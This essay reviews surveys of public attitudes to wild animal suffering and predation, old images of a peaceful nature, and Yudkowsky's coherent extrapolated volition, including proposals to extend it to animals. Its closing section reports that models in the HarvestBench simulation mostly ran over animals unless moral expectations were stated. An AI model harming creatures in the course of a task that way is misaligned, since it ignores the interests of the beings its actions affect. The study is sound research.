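In *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (2025), Sleegers, Moss and colleagues aimed to build a reliable questionnaire, not to poll the public. They ran four studies with a total of 2,866 people and published their plans for each study in advance. The resulting Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare scale has sixteen statements, four each on concern about wild animals' suffering, support for intervention, whether wild lives are pleasant, and whether attempts to help are useless. People rate each statement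 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

In March 2023, 830 people in the United Kingdom answered the final version. They averaged 5.38 on caring but 4.32 on intervention. Faunalytics' *Understanding People's Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare*, a summary of the study, adds that 90% said they cared about wild animals in pain whether the cause was human or natural. The people who most doubted that help would work were less keen to intervene, which explains part of the gap. But the average respondent leaned slightly towards thinking that people can help.

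The team also asked about seven specific measures, and support varied enormously:

| Measure | Average support (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Helping in natural disasters | 6.39 |
| Monitoring and rescuing | 6.00 |
| Vaccinating and healing | 5.65 |
| Providing for basic needs | 5.55 |
| Conducting research | 4.51 |
| Controlling fertility | 4.02 |
| Genetic manipulation | 2.64 |

The four most popular measures would leave the food chain much as it is, while herbivorization depends on the two least popular. People who cared more about wild animals were no more likely to support either of those two (the correlations were 0.01 and -0.02). Those who ranked humans further above other species were slightly more favorable to both. Perhaps people who care about wild animals see vaccination as helping an animal and changing its genes as interfering with it, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

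An earlier American survey found similar unease about gene editing in wildlife. The Wildlife Society's *Public skeptical of gene editing for wildlife conservation* reports that more than 80% of 1,600 adults thought managing wildlife this way was at least somewhat risky, though over half also saw some benefit. Respondents found helping an endangered species survive more acceptable than eliminating a population. This gives a little support to Bruers and colleagues, who expected the public to prefer converting predators to wiping them out. But the survey was about conservation, and turning predators into plant-eaters is a stranger idea than making an endangered species hardier.

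The British study cannot show what its respondents thought about predation. Only one of its sixteen statements mentions predators, and it says that humans should try to protect wild animals from "natural threats such as predators and disease". Someone who wants to vaccinate badgers but leave foxes alone could reasonably agree or disagree with that. The study's average for intervention also combines this statement with three others.

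### The idyllic view of nature

People who want to help wild animals have long explained the public's lack of interest by saying that most people hold an idyllic view of nature, in which animals that humans leave alone live in harmony and are mostly happy. Horta argued against this idyllic view in 2010. If it were common and made people indifferent, those who held it most firmly should care least about suffering in the wild.

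Sleegers and colleagues found that the view is common but does not seem to make people indifferent. Their respondents averaged 5.05 on the statements that wild animals live good or pleasant lives. Those who agreed more strongly cared slightly more about wild animals (a correlation of 0.19) and were slightly more willing to intervene (0.18), but the belief accounted for less than 4% of the variation in either attitude. The correlations fell to 0.13 and 0.14 after the team controlled for factors such as age, income and a general tendency to agree with statements. In the earlier studies, the belief was barely correlated with the other attitudes.

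The team suggests that people may be more willing to help animals whose lives they think are mostly good, because the suffering then stands out and looks easier to fix. Alternatively, the four statements may have failed to capture the idyllic view. This second explanation deserves more weight, because none of the statements mentions harmony between animals or how they die. Browning and Veit think it quite possible that many wild lives contain more pleasure than pain, and a reader they had convinced could agree with all four statements while knowing how hyenas kill a wildebeest. The high average therefore shows that people think wild lives are good, but not that they imagine nature without predation.

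### Questions about predators

The most direct question about predators comes from a survey of 1,371 American volunteers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* gives the wording of its three questions, each of which people answered on a scale from 1 to 5:

- The first asked whether humanity should reduce wild animals' suffering even if this meant significant changes to nature.
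- The second asked about redesigning ecosystems to have less infection, disease and predation, even if some species became rarer or disappeared.
- The third asked about "removing or reducing the number of predators" and managing their prey to prevent overpopulation.

The third question describes something close to McMahan's proposal. Support for it and for redesigning ecosystems began relatively low, while the vague first question drew more support. Faunalytics does not give the averages, so "low" could mean that most people were opposed or only that they were lukewarm. The third question also covers thinning out predators, so a rancher who wanted fewer coyotes might say yes without considering the welfare of deer.

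No large survey seems to have simply asked people whether they would end predation if they could, but some studies have measured how people feel when they watch it. Prokop, Balcerčík and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of fear and compassion on human willingness to protect predators*, showed 225 Slovak adults ten short silent videos in which a lion, cheetah, leopard, cougar or snake attacked its prey. The predator made a kill in half of the videos and failed in the other half. Viewers felt sorrier for prey that died than for prey that got away, and sorrier for predators that failed than for those that succeeded.

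The researchers also asked whether the law should protect each species. Viewers were more willing to protect the predators than the prey, whichever animal had won, with support highest for lions and lowest for hares. Legal protection is mainly for species in danger of dying out, and people have heard far more about threatened lions than about threatened hares, so these answers don't show that viewers valued a predator's meal above its prey's life. They do suggest that someone can pity a gazelle caught by a cheetah and still want cheetahs to exist. The viewers were 24 years old on average, two-thirds were women, and the researchers found many of them through social media or friends of friends, so other Slovaks might have answered differently.

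Prokop and colleagues also cite two studies in which most zoo visitors disapproved of feeding live rabbits to cheetahs and tigers, and infer that people tend to see predation negatively. But a keeper chooses to feed a tiger a live rabbit and could use dead meat instead. A person could agree with Ashoka's edict against feeding one animal to another and still not object to tigers hunting in a forest.

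Most survey questions about predators concern their conflicts with people. Ohio State University's *What do Americans think about wildlife?* describes a 2018 survey that asked whether someone should kill coyotes that kill pets. Nearly 60% agreed in states such as Wyoming and Alabama, but only about 30% did in states such as California and Massachusetts. *Predicting the intention to protect wolves* surveyed university students in Turkey and Germany, reaching beyond the usual rich Western countries, but it weighed wolves against human interests. Neither result shows what people think about predators killing wild animals such as deer or rabbits.

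### An injured elk and some hungry deer

*Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?* describes a 2016 experiment in which Animal Charity Evaluators tested whether leaflets against eating meat also change people's views about wild animals. The charity showed each of 612 people on Mechanical Turk one of three leaflets, chosen at random. The leaflets were about cruelty on farms, the environmental damage caused by animal farming and, for comparison, homeless shelters. Each person then rated seven proposals on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

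The average respondent supported treating an elk that wolves had injured and giving birth control to deer that were starving and falling ill in a forest without predators, but opposed poisoning rabbits to save native plants in Australia. Support for the deer proposal was stronger than support for fertility control in Britain, which received a neutral 4.02. The samples differ, but so do the descriptions, because the American respondents were told that the deer were starving and that the method was painless.

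The cruelty leaflet made no difference to the overall score. People who had read the environmental leaflet scored 0.7 points lower, on a scale from -15 to 15, than those who had read about homelessness. The difference just missed the significance threshold the charity had set in advance (p = 0.060, against 0.05). The score is also debatable, because it counted paving over a wetland and burning rainforest for palm oil as good for wild animals, on the assumption that most of their lives are not worth living. Most respondents opposed both projects, perhaps because they thought wild lives are good, as the British respondents did, or perhaps because they valued the habitats themselves.

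Among the individual questions, the environmental leaflet had its clearest effect on the one about the elk. Its readers were less willing to treat the animal than readers of the cruelty leaflet were. In their third study, Sleegers and colleagues similarly found that people with stronger environmental attitudes cared more about wild animals but were less willing to intervene.

People who supported birth control for the deer were also slightly less likely to support treating the elk, which is not what one would expect if people were simply for or against helping wild animals. In a second experiment, about 600 people answered 21 questions meant to reveal the pattern behind such answers. Greig (2017), in *Effects of Farmed Animal Advocacy Messaging on Attitudes Towards Policies and Decisions*, identified four fairly separate attitudes: wanting more habitat, wanting to reduce suffering across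 a population, wanting to save an individual animal, and accepting euthanasia for animals with little hope of survival. This time, people given the cruelty leaflet wanted more habitat than people given the environmental one, the opposite of what the charity had predicted. Greig puts little weight on this result, partly because the study was rushed.

The distinction between saving an individual and helping a population is more useful here than the effect of any leaflet. Shabkar, who defended waterfowl from an eagle, would have treated the elk at once. But being willing to bandage an elk does not commit someone to changing what happens to whole populations, which McMahan's argument requires.

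### Scientists and students

Any attempt to change wild animals' lives would need biologists. Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020) reports some biologists' views on such attempts. Animal Ethics, a charity that promotes concern for all animals that can feel, emailed 3,905 scholars in 23 countries and received 111 completed surveys, a response rate of 2.8%. Volunteers also surveyed 226 life sciences students.

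The survey described three imaginary research projects: a vaccine against a painful disease, ways to reduce harm to animals in cities, and ways to help animals survive extreme weather. Among the scholars, 92% agreed that the city project would produce important and useful knowledge, 89% said so of the vaccine and 85% of the weather project. The students' figures were similar. Fewer scholars expected departments at their own universities to support the work (73% for the weather project, 62% for the city project and 56% for the vaccine).

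These figures almost certainly overstate the enthusiasm of biologists in general. Scholars who think the subject is silly are unlikely to answer an email about it, and the charity had chosen the three projects because they seemed promising in earlier interviews. Respondents who agreed that research would be useful also did not necessarily want to act on it. When asked about obstacles, they mentioned money far more often than principle, but some did object to interfering with natural selection, and one student wrote, "It's nature, let it be".

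None of the three projects involved predators. The survey reached beyond the richest countries, since 69 of the 111 scholars worked in Latin America, including 27 in Colombia. But they were all academics who had volunteered. Neither this survey nor the larger ones sampled people in India, where Jain and Hindu ideas about harming animals might lead to quite different answers.

### First answers

Many respondents were probably considering these questions for the first time, and some in the British studies said so. When Sleegers and colleagues tested early versions of their statements, people often thought of human-caused harm even when the wording was meant to include natural harm. The team did not ask the same people again later, so nobody knows how stable the answers are.

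There is some evidence that these opinions change easily. After the 1,371 American volunteers had answered their three questions, each read a paragraph in favor of helping wild animals and answered again. Support for removing or reducing predators rose by roughly 10% among those who read about stewardship or active participation, and by about 5% among those who read about intervention. Support for the vague aim in the first question fell in every group, by nearly 20% among those who read about intervention. These opposite shifts would be odd if people had settled views on either the specific plans or the general aim. Some of the volunteers may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

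People who have read only one side of an argument have not yet thought it through. None of the paragraphs was meant to argue for leaving nature alone, and the survey didn't describe what happened on the Venezuelan islands when predators disappeared. Surveys like these can show how people now react to a measure described in a sentence or two, but not their extrapolated values, which would take far more reflection to work out.

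The low score for genetic manipulation, for example, could come from at least two different beliefs. One respondent might fear that altered animals would suffer or that an ecosystem would collapse, and might drop the objection if the change proved safe. Another might think that a lion ought to hunt, and would still object if the change worked perfectly. None of these surveys had respondents assume, as McMahan does, that ending predation would do no greater harm.

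## What an extrapolation of human values would take from these images

Surveys record how people feel about suffering in the wild when a stranger first asks them. The old images of a peaceful nature are a different kind of evidence, because people kept copying, reciting and painting them for centuries. The table compares eighteen visions, old and new. Three of them describe a past in which predators did not yet kill, and the table lists these under conversion.

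| Vision | Outcome | Who brings it about | When | Who mainly gains | Literal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dilmun | Conversion | Nobody | Distant past | Unclear | Unclear |
| Enmerkar's spell | Removal | Not stated | Past or future | People | Unclear |
| Isaiah 11 | Conversion | God | Future | Farmers, children, livestock | Disputed |
| Genesis 1 | Conversion | God | Beginning of the world | All land animals | Disputed |
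| Plato's *Statesman* | Conversion | Divine spirits | Distant past | People and animals | No, a myth about kingship |
| Virgil's fourth *Eclogue* | Conversion or removal | Not stated | Near future | Livestock and their owners | Doubtful |
| Zoroastrian renewal | Removal | Gods and the faithful | End of history | People | Yes |
| The Pure Land | Emptying | The Buddha Amitabha | Now, in another world | Those reborn there | Yes |
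| *Yoga Sutra* | Conversion | A saint's presence | Now | Animals near the saint | Apparently |
| Shantideva | Not stated | A bodhisattva's merit | Not stated | Wild prey | As a wish |
| Aquinas | Emptying | God | End of history | Nobody in particular | Yes |
| Wesley | Conversion | God | End of history | Every animal that suffered | Yes |
| Fourier | Removal | The earth, after social reform | Future | People | Yes |
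| Shelley | Conversion | Custom, after social reform | Future | People, livestock, birds | Partly |
| Schopenhauer | Emptying | People who renounce desire | Possible future | Nobody is left to gain | Yes |
| Wells | Removal and conversion | People | Parallel world | People | Fiction |
| Pearce | Mainly conversion | People | Future | Wild prey | Yes |
| McMahan | Removal | People | If it becomes safe | Wild prey | Yes |

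Eight visions convert predators and four remove them, and only three end with no wild animals. These counts overstate the preference for tame predators, because Wesley, Shelley and Pearce all borrowed from Isaiah. Without them, the count is five to four.

Lambs, kids and calves appear repeatedly in these visions and deer hardly ever do, probably because the people who told the stories kept livestock. In many of the visions, the first promise is human safety. Wild prey are clearly among the main beneficiaries in only four cases, and all of them except Shantideva's date from 1781 or later.

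### Coherent extrapolated volition

What people have imagined may differ from what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to turn what they would want into a goal for an AI far more capable than any human. He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and still hands him box A has not really helped him, because Fred wants the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

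The AI would work out what everyone alive would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up further together. It would then act where these extrapolated volitions agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example in which nearly everyone would want protection from a murderous AI but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect them and leave the toppings alone.

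Yudkowsky suggested that agreement should depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. He also thought the AI should need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. Before he finished the essay, he decided that these rules might belong to a later stage, which humanity's volition would design for itself. Under such rules, redesigning the world's food chains would need very wide agreement. A much smaller group could probably stop a plan to carry wolves and gazelles to another planet.

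The AI would extrapolate the values of people now living, so Isaiah and Plato would have no direct say. When asked whether it would take the wishes of past and present humans as data and extend the trends, Yudkowsky replied that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind, and he meant the minds of living people. An old image therefore matters only if it has shaped those people or helps show what they want.

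Yudkowsky thought that guessing the result of extrapolating human values was fun but useless. He announced that anyone who wanted to do it on his mailing list would have to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of argument. His objection applies to any confident claim about what humanity would decide about predators such as wolves.

### Why reflection might strengthen the wish

If people who love wild nature do not realize how most wild animals die, knowing more could strengthen a wish to end predation. Brian Tomasik expects this to happen in *Does the Animal Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. He thinks some animal advocates who support wilderness will come to see that support as a mistake, as he did in 2005 and 2006. In *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, Horta (2015) repeats his own view that suffering outweighs well-being in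 nature, and adds that this matters more than the pleasure people get from contemplating nature.

The images also fit Yudkowsky's idea of becoming the people we wish we were. In several traditions, animals make peace around a revered person, such as Patanjali's saint, a Jina or Isaiah's just king. People who tell such stories seem to think perfect goodness would have this effect. If they became more like their own ideal, they might care more about the harm predators do to their prey.

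Moral concern has often widened over time, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to anticipate this. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that later generations might regard as a crime. The table does not establish a similar trend, though it seems to show one, from concern for the shepherd's lamb to concern for Pearce's zebra. Shantideva pitied wild prey a thousand years before Wesley did, and the views of a few philosophers today do not show what everyone else will come to believe.

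A stronger wish might not lead to Isaiah's world. Tomasik came to reject the idea that flourishing wildlife is good, and someone who agrees with him may prefer fewer wild animals to gentler ones.

### Symbols, missing voices and the price

Maimonides and Hicks would object that the animals in these images stand for people. If so, an AI that modelled someone who loves Hicks's paintings might find only a wish for human reconciliation, which it could grant without changing any animals. But Wesley, Shantideva and Pearce meant actual animals, so at least some people have wanted predation to end.

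The surviving texts are also a selected sample. Scribes copied Isaiah's lines for more than two thousand years, while most people who saw a hawk take a mouse left no record of what they thought. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about human kindness in general, that perhaps only 20% of people are kind and they account for all the famous examples people like to remember.

This bias could badly mislead a historian, but not an AI that modeled everyone alive, including people who never write anything down. The wish to end predation would not have to be common to affect the result. Arbital argues that a small group who strongly oppose hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from hurting them. That argument is much weaker for predation, because many people want there to be tigers that hunt, and they may care as much as those who want to end predation.

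The wish might also fade once people learned how removing predators can harm ecosystems. Mikkelson (2018) argues in *Convergence and Divergence Between Ecocentrism and Sentientism Concerning Net Value* that natural ecosystems generally involve more good than harm, and that predation tends to bring net benefits. He thinks animal ethics and environmental ethics should both accept this. A reader who was persuaded and then learned about the Venezuelan islands might well decide to leave wolves as they are. Mikkelson and Horta disagree partly about facts, and Yudkowsky expected better knowledge to settle many such disagreements.

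Bruers and colleagues could reply that much of the harm comes from removing predators without controlling the births of plant-eaters. Their paper opens with quotations from Gompertz's dialogue and Leopardi's Icelander, but they propose ways to manage herds that neither writer had. A very capable AI might reduce the harm further, though that would not satisfy people who think a lion ought to hunt.

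Nobody has tested how full knowledge of both sides would affect the wish for a world without predation. In the closest experiment, an American one that Faunalytics describes, the volunteers read only one side.

Perhaps people would not need to agree about predation. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. With enough land, one reserve could have lions that hunt and another could have lions that graze. This might satisfy the people who disagree, but it would not help the gazelles in the first reserve, which would still be hunted.

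### Belief in a redeemable nature

Religious belief may support the wish for nature without predation in a way that extrapolating human values would disturb. Thornhill and Morris (2006), in *Animal liberationist responses to non-anthropogenic animal suffering*, ask how people who want to free animals from human cruelty should respond to suffering that humans do not cause. They find no answer entirely satisfactory. The reasons for ending suffering that people cause apply just as well to suffering in the wild. But they find it counter-intuitive to manage habitats in detail to prevent that suffering, and think doing so would eliminate the intrinsic value of the animals' lives. They prefer to accept that each animal's life is valuable in itself.

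Thornhill and Morris also suggest that animal liberation and environmentalism make sense together only if nature is redeemable, either in roughly Hindu terms or in those of some Biblical defenders of animals. The two are hard to combine because, in a view of Callicott's that the philosopher Dale Jamieson quotes, the land ethic gives lakes and forests a greater value than individual animals. A Christian who expects God to tame the lion can love the lion and pity the lamb without choosing between them, but might have to decide which matters more if he lost that hope.

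If knowing more led people to give up their religion, they might still wish for a peaceful nature. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. When he learns that there are no such beings, he still wants to stop hating, and this desire grows stronger over the years. Pearce is a real example of someone whose wish does not depend on its religious setting. He wants Isaiah's peaceful lion but expects people to produce it.

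The complaint about managing habitats also applies to Pearce. But it isn't obvious what a deer would lose if people prevented some births and its own life became longer and less painful. Thornhill and Morris need to explain why the value of the deer's life depends on people leaving the deer alone.

### An invented scoring example

Suppose that people, after full reflection, wanted no animal to be eaten, the wolf to still exist, and the animals to live well. The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented.

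| Outcome | No one is eaten | The wolf is still there | The animals live well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature as it is | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Conversion | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Removal | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Emptying | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Conversion gets 5 for the wolf because people disagree about whether a grazing wolf is still a wolf. It scores lower than removal on how well the animals live because former carnivores might digest plants badly. Both scores assume that birth control works. Emptying gets 0 in the last column because there would be no animals.

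Combining the scores means deciding how much each wish matters. The next table gives the wolf a weight of 10%, a third or 60%, and splits the rest equally between the other two wishes.

| Weight on the wolf | Nature as it is | Conversion | Removal | Emptying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.7 | **8.1** | 4.5 |
| One third | 4.7 | **7.0** | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 60% | **6.8** | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

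Removal ranks first if the wolf's weight is below about 17%, conversion if it is between about 17% and 55%, and nature as it is if it is above about 55%. Three people who agree on every score but weight the wolf differently could therefore want different worlds. If they kept those weights after reflection, Yudkowsky's AI would have no agreement to act on.

Emptying does as well as removal on killing and on wolves but worse on how well the animals live, so it cannot beat removal under any weighting. The two tie only if how well the animals live is given no weight.

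Minimizing suffering alone leads to a different answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wild animals suffer 100 units a year now, 40 after conversion, 30 after removal and none if there are no animals. An empty world is then the best outcome, and it would still be the best if conversion left only one unit of suffering. This holds even if the converted animals also enjoy 100 units of pleasure, because pleasure doesn't count. If the objective were pleasure minus suffering, the converted world would score 60 (100 minus 40) and the empty one zero, so the converted world would be better.

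Isaiah describes a wolf, a lamb and a child living together on a mountain where nothing hurts or destroys. An AI that aimed only at the absence of harm would have no reason to keep them, because nothing would hurt or destroy on an empty mountain either.

Yudkowsky warned against short lists of goals for this reason. He thought human psychology contains hundreds of separate drives, so an AI that followed ten principles would disregard everything its designers had left out. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues make a related point about current AI training in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They say an approach that only avoids harm leaves an AI with nothing positive to aim at, and they compare it to negative utilitarianism, which prioritizes reducing pain over promoting good things. They are mainly concerned with human well-being, but such an AI would also lack the goal of promoting what is good for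 wolves.

### Counting the animals' own wishes

Yudkowsky's AI would model only human minds, so a gazelle's wish not to be eaten would count only as far as people cared about it. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Adrià Moret proposed that the AI should extrapolate the volition of every being that can feel, adding future beings as they come into existence.

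Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the head of the company that built it. Everyone else would then depend on those people's kindness. He thinks animals would similarly depend on human kindness, but would be in greater danger, given how people have treated them on farms. His main fear is suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if humans took wildlife to other planets or simulated it in computers without caring how the animals felt.

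Moret would include any creature with more than a negligible chance of being able to feel, which would cover many insects. For example, the AI would model a squirrel's mind and work out what the squirrel would want if it knew more and could reflect. Moret admits nobody has any idea what that would be.

Arbital gives three reasons not to include other mammals in the extrapolation. People might be wrong to think that mammals matter morally, and if they are right, their own extrapolated wishes will protect the animals anyway. Extrapolated animals might also want something terrible, such as to rule over other suffering animals. Finally, people who do not care about animals could object that they had lost influence unfairly. Arbital also argues against including every intelligent species in the universe, because many might have volitions as alien as that of an ichneumon wasp, a member of the family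 that troubled Darwin.

The second worry, about terrible wishes, is most pressing in the case of predators, since many of them want to hunt. Moret replies that the desire to be free of intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, so the victims' wishes would count extremely heavily. Schopenhauer compared the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten, and under Moret's plan a similar comparison would help decide what the AI did.

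That reply is convincing for astronomical suffering but less decisive in an ordinary forest. A wolf that never catches anything starves, and its wish to avoid starving is also very strong. To satisfy both the wolf and its prey, the AI would have to feed the wolf something else, so counting their wishes seems to favor conversion. Contraception could remove wolves without starving any, but it might go against a wolf's wish to have pups.

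Moret does not conclude that people should definitely try his plan, because an AI designed to care about all sentient beings might do them more harm through a small mistake than one designed to care less. In the worst case, it could pursue the opposite of its goal. People who strongly prefer to count only humans might also react in ways that leave animals worse off.

### What AI models say about predation

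Current AI models can give an opinion on predation, but most tests are about how people treat animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reviews several earlier tests and notes that they score what models write, not what they do. One of these tests, from *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), includes questions about wildlife management. It has thirteen criteria, such as whether an answer considers the interests of animals that may be able to feel, but none is specifically about predation.

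The most direct answers come from the AI company Opper, which publishes models' votes on yes-or-no questions. In Opper's *Should we eliminate wild animals to prevent suffering*, the model Grok 4 votes no, partly because suffering is "a natural part of existence". It also votes no in Opper's *Should we let wild animals suffer*, but there it lists predation among the causes of immense suffering and says people could prevent much of that suffering. The votes are consistent, since a person can want to help wild animals without wanting to wipe them out. The reasons are harder to reconcile, and the wording of each question may have influenced them. An answer in Opper's *Can we ethically reduce the suffering of wild animals* supports careful measures such as fertility control if they do not cause greater suffering overall. Single answers like these are weak evidence of how models usually respond.

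Models' behavior can depend just as heavily on wording. *HarvestBench* (2026) gave nine models control of simulated vehicles and recorded 7,201 decisions to test whether they would give something up to avoid killing animals. When the instructions didn't mention moral expectations, the models almost always ran the animals over. The models also drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which the paper attributes more to protecting property than to compassion. Isaiah's list of prey has the same bias, since it includes lambs but no deer.

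Training can change a model's answers too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that favored compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two models scored almost the same.

Even a model with stable opinions would be a poor substitute for extrapolated human values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative sample of people. The models relied on different moral foundations from the sample and from one another, and the differences were larger in more capable models.
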